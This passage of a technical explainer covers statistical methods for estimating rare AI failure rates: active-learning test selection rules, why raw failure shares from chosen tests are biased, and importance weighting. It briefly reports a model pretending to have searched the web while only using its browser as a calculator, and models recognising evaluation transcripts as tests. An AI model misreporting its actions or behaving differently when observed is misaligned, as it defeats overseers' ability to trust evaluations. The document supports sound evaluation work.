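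None of these rules can steer tests towards failures until the predicted mean μ varies between prompts. While μ is the same everywhere and below the threshold, U is lowest, and the straddle score and P are highest, where s is largest, so every rule chooses the same tests as the maximum-variance rule. As with the stretching method, this lasts roughly until the first failure if the tests give only verdicts, and ends sooner if they give graded scores. Even after the predicted means differ, the U function and the highest failure probability pick the same prompt as long as every predicted mean is below the threshold, because the surrogate can then be wrong only by predicting a pass where the system fails.

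### The U function

Echard, Gayton and Lemaire (2011), in *AK-MCS*, introduced the U function for structural engineering, where a test is often a slow computer simulation. The name stands for active learning with kriging (the geostatisticians' word for Gaussian process regression) and Monte Carlo simulation. The method works as follows:

1. Draw a large sample of inputs from the operating distribution.
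2. Test a small starting set and fit the Gaussian process.
3. Compute U at every untested input in the sample, and test the input where it is lowest.
4. Refit and repeat until the surrogate is confident about every input.
5. Report the share of the sample where the predicted mean is on the failing side of the threshold.

The surrogate puts an input on the wrong side of the threshold with probability Φ(−U), so it is most likely to misclassify the input with the lowest U. For B, this probability is 25%.

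The standard benchmark is the four-branch function, which takes two normally distributed variables and fails on about 0.4% of inputs. In *Sequential design of computer experiments for the estimation of a probability of failure* (2010), Bect, Ginsbourger and colleagues ran the U function on it 100 times, each time with ten starting tests and a sample of 30,000 inputs. The estimate stayed within 10% of the sample's true failure rate after an average of 21 further tests, and within 1% after 36. Reaching 1% therefore took about 46 tests in total, while plain Monte Carlo would have needed all 30,000 to get the sample's exact rate.

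This saving is real, but it would be a mistake to expect it elsewhere. Bect and colleagues knew the right answer, so they could tell when the estimate had settled. A tester who doesn't know the answer has to run more tests to be sure. The sample of 30,000 also has a relative sampling error of about 9%, which no choice of tests within it can reduce.

The most important reservation is that the benchmark hardly tests the search for a first failure, because about seven of the ten starting tests already fail. Bect and colleagues spread these tests evenly over a square from −6 to 6 in each input. The safe region around the centre has an area of about 43, out of 144 for the whole square, so failures fill 70% of the square even though they make up only 0.4% of use. The benchmark therefore measures how fast the rule refines the boundary between safe inputs and failures when the tester already has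 examples of both.

*Reliability Analysis of Performance Functions via Adaptive Sequential Sampling* (Vořechovský, 2025) gives a later example with a harder start. The function being tested has seven separate failure zones and a failure rate of 0.26%, so the ten starting tests, drawn from the operating distribution, would usually all pass. The U function still identified all seven zones within 82 runs. In this example the score falls steadily with distance from the centre, so passing tests are enough to indicate that failures lie further out. A language model's harmfulness scores may or may not follow such a steady trend.

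Sadeghi, Mueller and Redford (2022) compared surrogates fitted to scores and to pass/fail verdicts in *An Active Learning Reliability Method for Systems with Partially Defined Performance Functions*, using a simple mathematical model of a self-driving car joining a main road. Their version of AK-MCS, which used the distance between the cars as a score, stopped after 81 tests on average and correctly estimated the failure rate at 3.8%. A surrogate fitted only to pass/fail verdicts estimated 3.5%. But its predicted probability of misclassification stayed high, and it had not met the stopping rule when they ended the run after 150 chosen tests.

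### Straddle and level-set estimation

*Active Learning For Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries* (Bryan, Schneider and colleagues, 2005) proposed the straddle rule, which favours inputs that are both near the threshold and far from earlier tests. Bryan and colleagues had found fault with two simpler rules. They argued that if you choose the input with the highest probability of misclassification, then once you find a point near the boundary, you keep testing around it. Choosing the input with the highest variance avoids this problem but spreads tests over the whole space, including parts far from the threshold.

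In the paper's experiments, the straddle rule needed 106 tests to classify 99% of a two-dimensional space correctly, compared with 207 for the maximum-variance rule and 617 for random testing. To reach 95% accuracy on a four-dimensional function, they needed 1,265, 2,320 and 6,254 tests respectively. Using the mean as well as the variance therefore roughly halved the number of tests. However, the boundaries in these problems wound through the whole space. In the running example, a surrogate that predicts a pass for every prompt is already 99.9% accurate.

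One result from Bryan and colleagues seems to contradict the benchmark for AK-MCS. On two-dimensional problems, their entropy rule, which ranks inputs in exactly the same order as the U function, had not reached the target after 10,000 tests. This is probably because they drew 1,000 fresh candidates at each step, so there was always another one almost exactly on a stretch of boundary that they had already explored. There, |μ − t| is close to zero, so U is too, however small s has become. AK-MCS instead works through a fixed sample and tests each input at most once. Vořechovský also criticises the U function for placing too many tests in explored regions when the set of candidates is very dense, as is a pool of 100,000 prompts with many near-duplicates.

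Bryan and colleagues also used their method to find which values of seven cosmological parameters fit measurements of the universe's background radiation. They modelled the size of each fit's error rather than its confidence level, because the confidence level is zero for most parameter values and so can't separate a poor fit from a terrible one. For the same reason, a tester should prefer a harmfulness score that varies among passed tests to one that is almost always zero.

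The straddle rule came without a proof that it works. Gotovos and colleagues (2013), in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation*, supplied one for a close relative. Their algorithm keeps a confidence interval, μ ± √β·s, for every input. When the whole interval lies on one side of the threshold, give or take a tolerance ε, the algorithm classifies the input and stops considering it. The next test goes to the most ambiguous of the remaining inputs, and the run ends when none remain. If the algorithm uses only the latest interval for each input, its ambiguity is

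√β·s − |μ − t|,

which is the straddle score with √β in place of 1.96.

Gotovos and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every input that the algorithm misclassifies has a true score within ε of the threshold. The proof assumes that the true function is a random draw from the Gaussian process that the tester is using. It also needs a large multiplier. For N inputs, their formula at the nth test is

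β = 2 log( N π² n² / (6δ) ).

With 100,000 prompts and δ = 0.05, √β is 5.5 at the first test and 7.6 at the thousandth. The version with the guarantee therefore gives far more weight to uncertainty than the straddle rule does and behaves more like the maximum-variance rule. This is an advantage when failures are rare.

### Choosing the test that most improves the estimate

The U function and the straddle rule look at one candidate at a time. Bect and colleagues propose rules that ask how much a test would reduce the error in the failure rate itself, which they call stepwise uncertainty reduction. The ideal rule would minimise the expected squared error of the estimate after the next test, but they found no practical way to compute it, so they minimise upper bounds. The simplest of these is

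J(x) = E[ Σ p(y) τ(y) ], summed over all inputs y,

where τ(y) is the probability of misclassifying y after a test at x, and E averages over the results that the test might give.

To compute J(x), the program takes a range of possible results at x (Bect and colleagues found that 12 were enough). For each one, it updates the surrogate as if the test had given that result, recalculates τ for every input in the pool and adds up the values. J(x) is the average of these totals, weighted by how likely each result is. The program then tests the input with the smallest J.

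With 100,000 candidate prompts, this takes about 120 billion predictions per test. Bect and colleagues therefore restrict both the candidates and the sum to the few hundred inputs with the highest current τ. Using 500 inputs reduces the number of predictions to 3 million. In their experiments, this shortcut made almost no difference to the results.

On the four-branch function, the best of their rules needed 16 tests after the starting set to settle within 10% of the right answer, while the U function needed 21. Both needed about 36 to settle within 1%. They also compared the rules on thousands of functions with one to three inputs and a failure rate of 2%. Stepwise uncertainty reduction did best there too, and the simpler rules still did much better than spreading the tests evenly. They generated these functions from the same Gaussian process they used as the surrogate, so the kernel was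 always right, which a tester can't count on.

Their experiments with another rule isolate the effect of the mean. The rule minimises the average variance but gives extra weight to inputs whose predicted score is near the threshold, and a setting controls how near they must be. With a narrow window, the rule took an average of 37 tests to settle within 1%. With a wide window, the mean hardly mattered and the tests spread out over the space. The average rose to 80 tests, and 17% of the runs had not settled after 200.

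### Finding failures, mapping the boundary and estimating the rate

The best choice among A, B and C depends on what the tester wants.

To find any failure, the tester should pick C, which has the highest failure probability. After the first failure, repeating this choice mostly produces near-copies of it. For example, a tester who found that a model fails on juggling problems with the fraction 2/7 could collect hundreds more failures by changing the juggler's name. Gotovos and colleagues distinguish their own aim from active search, which tries to sample as many members of one class as possible.

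If the goal is to locate the failure boundary, C is a poor choice because its class is almost certain. B is the natural choice if the tester already knows roughly where the boundary runs, and A is if parts of the boundary may lie elsewhere.

To estimate the failure rate, the tester also needs to know how much use each candidate represents. Suppose A, B and C each stand for a group of nearly identical prompts that all give the same result, and the groups are unrelated. Testing one prompt then reveals the result for its whole group, and reduces J by the group's share of use multiplied by its probability of misclassification.

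| Share of use | Reduction from testing A | Reduction from testing B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 0.1%, B 0.1% | 0.013 points | 0.025 points | B |
| A 1%, B 0.1% | 0.133 points | 0.025 points | A |
| A 0.1%, B 1% | 0.013 points | 0.252 points | B |

In the second row, the possible error from group A alone is larger than the running example's true failure rate of 0.1%. C never matters here because its probability of misclassification is only 0.6%.

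Shares of use make no difference to the other two goals. A failure on a prompt that one user in a million sends is still a failure, and the boundary depends only on the system's behaviour. If nobody sends a prompt at all, the system may still fail on it, and the boundary may still run past it, but it adds nothing to the rate. (A tester may prefer to find common failures because they do more harm. That tester is already partly interested in the rate.)

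Multiplying each prompt's score by p(x) doesn't change which prompts a rule selects from a random pool, because every prompt in the pool has the same p(x). Common uses appear as many similar prompts, and a rule that scores each prompt separately can't take their number into account. Stepwise uncertainty reduction can, because it sums over the whole pool.

Mapping the boundary and estimating the failure rate both require precise knowledge of the function near the threshold, so Bect and colleagues expect a rule designed for one to do reasonably well at the other. The small difference in performance between their rules and the U function on the four-branch benchmark supports this, at least with two inputs and a smooth score.

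### Quadrature with a warped Gaussian process

Quadrature estimates an average or integral numerically, so its rules for choosing points also apply to estimating a failure rate. Gunter, Osborne and colleagues (2014) observe in *Sampling for Inference in Probabilistic Models with Fast Bayesian Quadrature* that, with an ordinary Gaussian process, the best points again don't depend on the results. They made the choice of points depend on the results by using the fact that the quantity they wanted to average could not be negative.

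Their method puts the Gaussian process on a hidden function g and sets the quantity of interest to α + ½g², where α is a small positive constant. This is a warped Gaussian process. Squaring keeps the predictions positive and, like the logarithm, makes them more uncertain where they are high. The next test goes where the variance of the quantity multiplied by p(x) is highest. The squared quantity no longer follows a bell curve, so they approximate it with a Gaussian process in two ways. If μ and s now describe g, the scores to maximise are

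linearised: p² s² μ²

moment-matched: p² s² (½s² + μ²).

The moment-matched version uses the exact variance at each input, while the linearised version leaves out the ½s² term. Both scores include the operating distribution but no threshold, because the aim is to estimate an average rather than find a boundary.

The two approximations can lead to different choices. Suppose that the means and standard deviations of A, B and C describe g, and that p is the same for all three. The linearised scores are then 0, 0.058 and 0.090, which favours C, while the moment-matched scores are 0.328, 0.062 and 0.091, which favours A. A's linearised score is zero however uncertain A is, because its predicted mean is zero.

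Gunter and colleagues tested the method on 16 artificial functions of four variables, each with several bumps. They let it choose 500 points and gave random sampling the same computing time, enough for about 86,000 points. On average, their method still reached an error of 0.001 sooner. They designed it to compare statistical models, not to measure failures. Its advantage would be larger if each evaluation took as long as an AI test.

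### Failure regions that the first tests missed

A rule that follows the predicted mean can spend the whole budget around the failures it already knows about. The danger is greatest when failures are rare. Suppose a surrogate predicts a mean of 0 for every prompt in an unexplored region, and the threshold is 1. For its failure probability there to equal the true rate of 0.1%, its standard deviation has to be 0.32. Compare a prompt from this region with one near a known boundary, where the mean is 0.95 and the standard deviation is 0.05:

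| | Unexplored prompt | Prompt near the known boundary | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| U function | 3.09 | 1.00 | Known boundary |
| Straddle, multiplier 1.96 | −0.37 | 0.05 | Known boundary |
| Level-set rule, multiplier 5.5 | 0.77 | 0.22 | Unexplored |

The U function and the straddle rule keep choosing prompts near the known boundary until no doubtful ones remain there, which may not happen within the budget if the pool is large. With the large multiplier that Gotovos and colleagues need for their proof, the test goes to the unexplored region instead.

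Stopping rules can make this worse. Suppose the tester stops when U is at least 2 everywhere, so no prompt has more than a 2.3% chance of misclassification. The unexplored region meets this condition before anyone has tested it. If that region covers half the pool, the surrogate's probabilities imply about 50 failures there, but the method reports none because every predicted mean is below the threshold. When failures are rare, the stopping limit on the chance of misclassification has to be far below the failure rate.

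The size of the starting set matters for the same reason. Bect and colleagues call this choice an important and largely open question, and cite a rule of thumb of ten tests per input dimension. For a text embedding with 1,000 dimensions, that would be 10,000 tests, ten times the budget in the running example. They also warn that a good kernel fit isn't guaranteed when the tests come mostly from one target region. *AK-MCS-C2*, by Jaber, Chabridon and Mougeot, addresses overconfidence by adding conformal prediction, which sets error ranges without assuming the Gaussian process is right.

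A pool can also miss a failure region. At a failure rate of one in a million, 100,000 random prompts contain no failure about 90% of the time. *Extension of AK-MCS for the efficient computation of very small failure probabilities* replaces the plain random sample of candidates to estimate failure rates between one in a million and one in a billion.

The main theoretical result on adaptive quadrature also relies on continued exploration. In *Convergence Guarantees for Adaptive Bayesian Quadrature Methods*, Kanagawa and Hennig (2019) study rules that multiply an increasing function of the variance by a factor b(x), which may depend on earlier results. They prove that the estimated average converges to the true one if b(x) stays between two fixed positive limits for every input at every step. The rule eventually stops testing a region if b(x) falls to zero there, and eventually tests only that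 region if b(x) grows without limit there.

The linearised rule of Gunter and colleagues can break this condition because they use a prior mean of zero. Far from any test, μ is close to zero, so b(x) = μ² is too, and the rule may never select a test there. Kanagawa and Hennig fix this by using ½μ² + α instead. With α = 0.1 in the three-candidate example, A scores 0.081 and C scores 0.049, so A is tested next. A rule based on the logarithm of the quantity satisfies the condition without this change.

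The U function fails the condition too. Picking the lowest U is the same as picking the highest s × 1/|μ − t|, and the factor 1/|μ − t| grows without limit as the predicted mean approaches the threshold. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that AK-MCS converges, though it may still converge, because the condition is sufficient but perhaps not necessary.

The theorem assumes that the true function is smooth enough for the kernel. This rules out a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at a failure boundary, but the theorem can cover a language model whose probability of failure changes smoothly from prompt to prompt. Even then, the guarantee improves slowly with more tests when there are many dimensions. For very smooth kernels, the error shrinks at least as fast as exp(−D·n^(1/d)), where n is the number of tests, d is the number of dimensions and D is a constant. With ten dimensions, going from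 one test to 1,000 only doubles the exponent, and doubling it again takes about a million tests in total.

Kanagawa and Hennig also say that they haven't shown adaptive rules to be better than fixed designs. They cite earlier mathematical work which found that adapting to the results can't improve the worst case if the possible functions form a symmetric and convex set. Knowing that a function is never negative breaks the symmetry, so adapting may help in that case, but the evidence that it does comes from experiments.

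Several methods force some exploration. Zanette, Zhang and Kochenderfer (2018) choose the test that most enlarges the region they can confidently place above the threshold, and add a variance term to this criterion. They prove that their method keeps exploring in the long run even if the prior is wrong. Vořechovský adds candidate tests on a series of shells, each further from typical inputs than the last. The method keeps only the candidates that are uncertain enough, then picks the one whose untested surroundings contain the most probability under the operating distribution.

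A simpler safeguard is to choose some of the tests at random. If the tester chooses 300 of the 1,000 tests this way, there is a 95% chance that at least one will land in a failure region that accounts for 1% of use. For a region that accounts for 0.1%, the chance is only 26%.

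## Why is the share of failures among chosen tests not the failure rate?

At the end of a campaign the tester has a list of results, and the obvious number to report is the raw failure share. If a selection rule chose the tests, this number usually doesn't estimate the failure rate. When the rule picks input x with selection probability q(x), a test fails with probability

Σ q(x) f(x), summed over all inputs x,

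and the raw failure share averages out to this sum. The failure rate is the same sum with p(x) in place of q(x). So the raw failure share estimates how often the system would fail if users picked inputs the way the selection rule does.

Most rules change q(x) after every test. *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) proves that the expected raw share is then the average of the failure probabilities at each step, which generally isn't the true rate either.

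### A raw share twenty times too high

In the running example, suppose a surrogate has flagged 2,000 of the 100,000 prompts as risky, including 80 of the 100 that fail. For each of the 1,000 tests, the tester tosses a coin and draws a prompt from the flagged set on heads or from the whole pool on tails. Each prompt goes back after its test, so q(x) stays the same throughout.

The failure rate is 4% among the flagged prompts and 0.1% across the whole pool. The expected raw share of failures among the chosen tests is therefore ½ × 4% + ½ × 0.1% = 2.05%, about 20 times the true rate.

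| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 2,000 | 98,000 |
| Failing prompts | 80 | 20 |
| p(x) for each prompt | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| q(x) for each prompt | 0.0255% | 0.0005% |
| Contribution to the failure rate | 0.08% | 0.02% |
| Contribution to the expected raw share | 2.04% | 0.01% |

The tester picks each flagged prompt 25.5 times as often as its share of use would justify, and each unflagged prompt half as often as its share would. This works very well for finding failures, producing about 20 for every one that random testing would find.

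Running more tests doesn't remove the bias. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2% to 2.9% after 1,000 tests and from about 1.8% to 2.3% after 10,000. The interval narrows around 2.05%, so a reader who didn't know how the tester chose the prompts would become more confident in the wrong number.

The raw share also depends on the number of tests and on how well the rule finds failures. A perfect rule that never repeats a prompt would find all 100 failures in its first 100 tests. For the same system, the raw share would be 100% after those 100 tests and 10% after 1,000.

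OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports both kinds of figure for one model. OpenAI collected a set of difficult conversations around cases that its existing models handled badly. On this set, 17.8% of GPT-5.5's responses in the harassment category were unsafe. On a sample meant to resemble ordinary traffic, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of conversation turns might violate its harassment policy. The first figure is more than 300 times the second. Part of the gap comes from subject matter rather than the choice of hard cases, because the second figure counts turns on every topic. OpenAI warns that the error rates on the difficult set are "not representative of average production traffic".

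### The error can go either way

The bias of the raw share is Σ (q(x) − p(x)) f(x). This equals the covariance, over the operating distribution p, between f(x) and the ratio q(x)/p(x), which measures how heavily the rule over-selects an input. The raw share is therefore too high if the rule tends to over-select inputs that fail, too low if it tends to over-select inputs that pass, and unbiased if over-selection is uncorrelated with failure.

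The same procedure can overestimate or underestimate the failure rate. Suppose the developers fix all 80 flagged failures, and the tester repeats the campaign with the same flags. The true rate is now 0.02%, from the 20 failures that nobody flagged. The expected raw share is 0.01%, half the true rate, because half the tests go to flagged prompts, none of which now fail. The fixes reduced the true rate to a fifth of its old value, but they reduced the expected raw share to less than a two-hundredth.

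*Limitations of Assessing Active Learning Performance at Runtime* (Kottke, Schellinger and colleagues, 2019) shows both errors with a classifier that separates two overlapping groups. An ideal classifier for this data is wrong on 6.7% of cases overall, but on half of those at the boundary between the groups and about 1% of those at the centre of either group. The classifier looked much less accurate than it was when the 30 labelled cases came from near the boundary, and tended to look more accurate than it was when they came from far away. Rules like the U function, which test near the estimated failure boundary, will usually make the failure rate look too high.

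The maximum-variance rule spaces tests roughly evenly, so the expected raw share of failures is roughly the failure region's share of volume. The regions compared earlier each receive 0.1% of use, so the true failure rate is 0.1% in both cases. The expected raw share is 1% if the failures lie among unusual inputs, which is ten times too high, and 0.001% if they lie among common, similar ones, which is a hundred times too low. The tester can't tell from the raw share whether it is too high or too low.

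In the second case, which is the dangerous one, there is a 90% chance that all 10,000 evenly spaced tests pass. A tester who then applied the rule of three would report an upper limit of 0.03%, less than a third of the true rate. The rule holds only for tests drawn at random from the operating distribution.

### The bias does not cancel in comparisons

The raw share of failures is also unreliable for comparing two systems on the same chosen prompts when the choice depended on how one of the systems behaved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results for several models on a fixed set of attack prompts. Two older models refused less often than the new one, which OpenAI says is expected because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models.

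Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model fails 10% of the time on every prompt in a pool. A tester runs each prompt once and keeps only the prompts where the model failed, so the recorded failure share on those prompts is 100%. If the tester runs the same model on them again, it will fail on about 10%, which looks like a large improvement even though the model hasn't changed.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested how well such comparisons predict real changes. They looked at types of misbehaviour whose rate in real use rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between OpenAI models. Testing on prompts that had previously led models to misbehave predicted the direction of the change in 7 of 13 cases, about what chance would give. Replaying a representative sample of earlier conversations through the new model predicted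 it in 12 of 13. There were only 13 cases, and OpenAI was testing its own method, but the results don't support the hope that the bias cancels.

In red teaming, testers attack a system to provoke harmful output, and the attack success rate is the fraction of attacks that work. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that this rate estimates a quantity defined only relative to some distribution of prompts. Two success rates from different distributions therefore can't show which system is safer.

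### Going back to where failures turned up

All the errors so far come from testing some parts of the pool too often. A tester could try to correct this by computing the failure share in each region and weighting the regions by use. That works if the number of tests in a region doesn't depend on the results there. If the rule assigns more tests to regions where failures have already occurred, the share within each region is biased too, this time downwards.

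Suppose half of all tests in a region fail. The tester runs one test there, and runs a second only if the first fails.

| Results | Probability | Observed share |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 50% | 0 |
| Failure, then pass | 25% | 0.5 |
| Failure, then failure | 25% | 1 |

The expected share is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.375, although the true rate is 0.5. More follow-up testing increases the bias. If a first failure led to nine more tests, the expected share would be 0.275.

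Nie, Tian and colleagues explain in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) why a region's observed share of failures tends to be too low. If the first tests in a region happen to fail more often than its true rate, the rule for choosing tests sends more tests there, and these pull the share back towards the true rate. If the first tests happen to fail less often, the rule sends later tests elsewhere, and the share stays too low. The paper proves that every region's expected share is at or below its true rate if the rule meets two conditions. A higher observed share must never make the rule less likely to return to a region, and when the rule skips a region, the results there must not influence which other region it picks.

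Their simplest example has two regions. The tester runs one test in each, then runs a third in the region with the higher share of failures, or in the first region if they tie. If both regions have a true failure rate of 50%, the expected share of failures is only 43.75% in each.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a formula for the size of the bias:

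bias = −Cov(observed share, number of tests) / E[number of tests].

In the one-region example, the covariance is 0.1875 and the expected number of tests is 1.5. Dividing the first by the second and changing the sign gives a bias of −0.125, which is the expected share of failures, 0.375, minus the failure rate, 0.5. The plain maximum-variance rule with a fixed kernel doesn't have this bias, because the results don't affect where it tests.

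The bias is larger relative to the true rate when failures are rarer. With one follow-up test after a failure, the expected share of failures among a region's tests is μ(1 + μ)/2, where μ is the region's true failure rate. This is close to half the true rate when μ is small. Suppose a region accounts for 1% of use, fails 10% of the time and contains all the failures, so the overall failure rate is 0.1%. The expected share of failures among its tests is 5.5%. Weighting that by use gives an overall estimate of 0.055%, which is still little more than half the true rate.

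Reporting only the worst region has the opposite effect and makes the estimate too high. If ten regions each fail 10% of the time and the tester runs 20 random tests in each, the highest of the ten observed shares will be about 21% on average. Shin and colleagues studied a well-known algorithm that uses earlier results to choose each test, stops when one option has received most of the tests, and reports that option's average. They prove that this average is always biased upward. A tester who uses this method to find the worst region should expect to overstate its failure rate.

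### Stopping when the results look right

Even purely random tests give a biased share if the results decide when to stop. Suppose the tester draws prompts at random and stops at the first failure. If that takes N tests, the raw share is 1/N, and Shin and colleagues give its average as

r · ln(1/r) / (1 − r),

where r is the true rate. At r = 0.1% this is 0.69%, almost seven times too high. The few campaigns that fail early do most of the damage, since a failure within the first ten tests, which happens 1% of the time, produces a share of at least 10%. The exaggeration grows as failures become rarer, and at one in a million it reaches a factor of about 14. Capping the campaign at 1,000 tests barely changes the average at 0.1%, although 37% of campaigns then end with a share of zero.

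Stopping after a long run of passes instead makes the share of failures too low. If the tester stops as soon as 200 random tests in a row have passed, 82% of campaigns end at test 200 with no failures. The rest continue until they reach 200 passes in a row, and those passes lower their share of failures. The average raw share is about 0.07%, roughly 30% below the true rate of 0.1%.

In both cases, the expected number of failures still equals the true rate times the expected number of tests. Shin and colleagues prove this for any stopping rule, provided that the expected number of tests is finite. A company that ran hundreds of stop-at-first-failure campaigns could divide the total number of failures by the total number of tests and would get close to one in 1,000. The error comes from treating the share from one campaign, or the average of the shares from several, as the rate. Early stopping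 also invalidates the ordinary confidence interval, which needs its own correction.

The same three statisticians describe another source of bias, which they call rewinding, in *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (2019). An analyst rewinds by looking back over the data and reporting the average as it stood at some earlier moment. A tester would be doing this if they quoted the failure share as it stood in the best week of a campaign.

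### Errors that selection does not cause

Correcting for selection recovers only the failure rate the tester would have found by testing the whole pool. If the pool doesn't resemble real use, the corrected rate will still be wrong. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) aims to estimate the average over the pool because the wider distribution is unknown.

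Williams and colleagues tested how an outdated pool affects predicted rates of misbehaviour by replaying 100,000 random conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, through recent OpenAI models. The predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when the conversations came from recent traffic. Both samples were random, so selection bias did not contribute to the errors.

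The judge who decides what counts as a failure can also be wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from the choice of prompts. If a judge catches every real failure but also marks 0.5% of passes as failures, then even testing the entire pool in the running example would give a rate of about 0.6%, six times the true rate. When failures are this rare, false alarms can outnumber real failures even if the judge seldom makes mistakes.

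The test setup can also change the system's behaviour. Williams and colleagues predicted that one misbehaviour, in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, would occur in 1.7 of every 100,000 turns. After release, it occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000. They attribute most of this error to differences between the test environment and the real one. Systems may also behave differently if they recognise a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each traditional evaluation as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. In all these cases f(x) itself is wrong, so adjusting from q(x) to p(x) can't correct the error. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* warns against reading the raw share as a failure rate, and notes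 that even its corrected figures hold only if the simulator is faithful and the operating distribution is right.

### Why training can tolerate the bias

Researchers who use these selection rules to train models rarely correct for the bias. Farquhar and colleagues checked 15 highly cited papers on choosing images for training, and found that two mentioned the bias and none addressed it. This is partly justified, because a selection rule changes how often each kind of input appears in the data but not the right answer for a given input. In the running example, about 4% of tests on flagged prompts fail however many of them the tester runs. A flexible model can learn that figure for flagged prompts, and a much lower one for the rest, without any information about how common each kind is. A failure rate is an average over use, so calculating it requires that information.

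A simple model such as a straight line can't fit every part of a curved pattern, so its position depends on where the data are, and unusual points pull it away from typical ones. Farquhar and colleagues found that correcting the bias improved predictions for linear regression, but made no difference or made the results slightly worse for neural networks that classified images.

One explanation is that two biases partly cancel. A neural network overfits, meaning it does better on its training examples than on new ones, so its training error underestimates its error on new examples. The chosen examples are harder than typical ones, which pushes the estimate up. Correcting only for the choice of examples leaves the bias from overfitting with nothing to offset it.

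When a finished system is measured, nobody is adjusting it to fit the tests, so there is no overfitting for the selection bias to cancel, and all of the bias goes into the reported rate. If developers train on the failures and then retest on the same prompts, overfitting returns, and the result will probably look too good. MacKay noticed the bias in 1992 and dismissed it on Bayesian grounds, but his argument is about what a model should infer from the results, and doesn't justify reporting the raw share. Farquhar and colleagues recommend correcting the bias when the aim is evaluation. Their levelled unbiased risk estimator (LURE) does this by weighting each result according to its selection probability. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) applies LURE to language models.

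## How do random selection and weighting remove the bias?

A tester who knows how strongly a selection rule favoured each input can undo the bias with arithmetic. At each step, the tester draws an input at random with selection probability q(x), records that probability and runs the test. The result then gets an importance weight, w(x) = p(x)/q(x), which is the input's share of use divided by its chance of selection. An input that the rule selects ten times too often has a weight of 0.1, and one that it selects half as often as its use would justify has a weight of 2. After n tests, the importance-weighted estimate of the failure rate is

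r̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) f(xᵢ), summed over the n tests.

Passes add nothing to the sum, so the tester adds up the weights of the failures and divides by the number of tests.

The proof that this estimate has no bias takes one line. The expected contribution of a single test is

Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · f(x) = Σ p(x) f(x) = r,

because q(x) cancels, and an average of n such terms has the same expectation.

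The tester may also use earlier results to choose later tests. If the first ten results are used to set the selection probabilities for the eleventh test, q(x) still cancels for that test, whatever those results were. Weighting therefore removes even the bias that comes from returning to regions where failures turned up. However, the tester has to fix the number of tests in advance, because stopping at the first failure distorts a weighted estimate too.

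In the running example, half the draws came from the 2,000 flagged prompts and half from the whole pool. A flagged prompt has a weight of 0.001%/0.0255% = 0.039, and an unflagged prompt has a weight of 0.001%/0.0005% = 2. On average, 1,000 tests produce 20.4 flagged failures and 0.1 unflagged ones, a raw share of 2.05%. The weighted estimate is (20.4 × 0.039 + 0.1 × 2)/1,000, or 0.1%, which is the true rate.

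*Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) traces the idea to Horvitz and Thompson's 1952 work on surveys with unequal chances of selection. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford used it to train classifiers in *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2009), and warned that the biggest challenge is controlling the variance. Controlling the variance is also the main difficulty with rare failures.

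### Inputs that the rule can never select

The cancellation works only if q(x) is above zero for every input that can fail in use. *Active Risk Estimation* (Sawade, Landwehr and colleagues, 2010) requires this for every input that occurs in use, whether or not it can fail. A tester who knew which inputs were certain to pass could safely leave them out.

Suppose the tester draws only from the flagged prompts. Each then has a selection probability of 1/2,000 and a weight of 0.02. The expected estimate is 0.08%, because the 20 unflagged failures can never be drawn. In the general formula given by Farquhar and colleagues, the estimate falls short by the number of failures among the inputs that can't be drawn, divided by the size of the pool. Running more tests doesn't shrink this gap.

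A rule that always tests the top-scoring input, such as the maximum-variance rule, gives one input a selection probability of 1 at each step and all the others 0. No formula can correct for this afterwards. Suppose a second system gives the same results on every input the rule tested and fails on all the others. The rule would test the same inputs in the same order, so any formula would return the same estimate for both systems, even if one fails 0.1% of the time and the other 99%. The tester can dismiss the second system as implausible, but the estimate then depends on a model of where failures lie.

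### Making the selection random

The simplest remedy is to draw inputs with probability proportional to their score instead of taking the highest-scoring ones. This works for any score that is positive for every input, such as the surrogate's probability of failure.

If scores can be negative, the tester can make q(x) proportional to exp(score/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. Farquhar and colleagues suggest this conversion, known as softmax. Take the prompts A, B and C from the earlier comparison of selection rules, with straddle scores of 0.76, 0.39 and −0.11. At a temperature of 1, their selection probabilities are 47%, 33% and 20%. At 0.1, they are 97.6%, 2.4% and 0.016%. If each prompt accounts for a third of use, C's weight at the lower temperature is about 2,000. A low temperature therefore satisfies the condition but still gives a useless estimate, because the tester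 rarely draws C, and a single failure on it outweighs all the other results.

The third remedy limits the weights. The tester reserves a share ε of the draws for random testing from the operating distribution and uses the rule to choose the rest. Every input then has q(x) ≥ ε·p(x), so no weight can exceed 1/ε. The method comes from *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (Hesterberg, 1995). Because the weights are limited, even a bad surrogate can't raise the variance of the estimate to more than about 1/ε times the variance under random testing.

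Farquhar and colleagues describe a version in which the remaining draws all go to the top-scoring input. This is unbiased but wastes most of the tests. With ε = 10% and 1,000 tests, about 900 tests go to top-scoring prompts, whose weights are close to zero because their selection was almost certain. The other 100 or so have weights of about 10. The standard error is then roughly what 100 random tests would give, about 0.3%, which is three times what 1,000 random tests would give. To gain precision, the rule's own draws have to be spread over many promising inputs, as the draws from the flagged set are.

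### LURE: drawing from a pool without replacement

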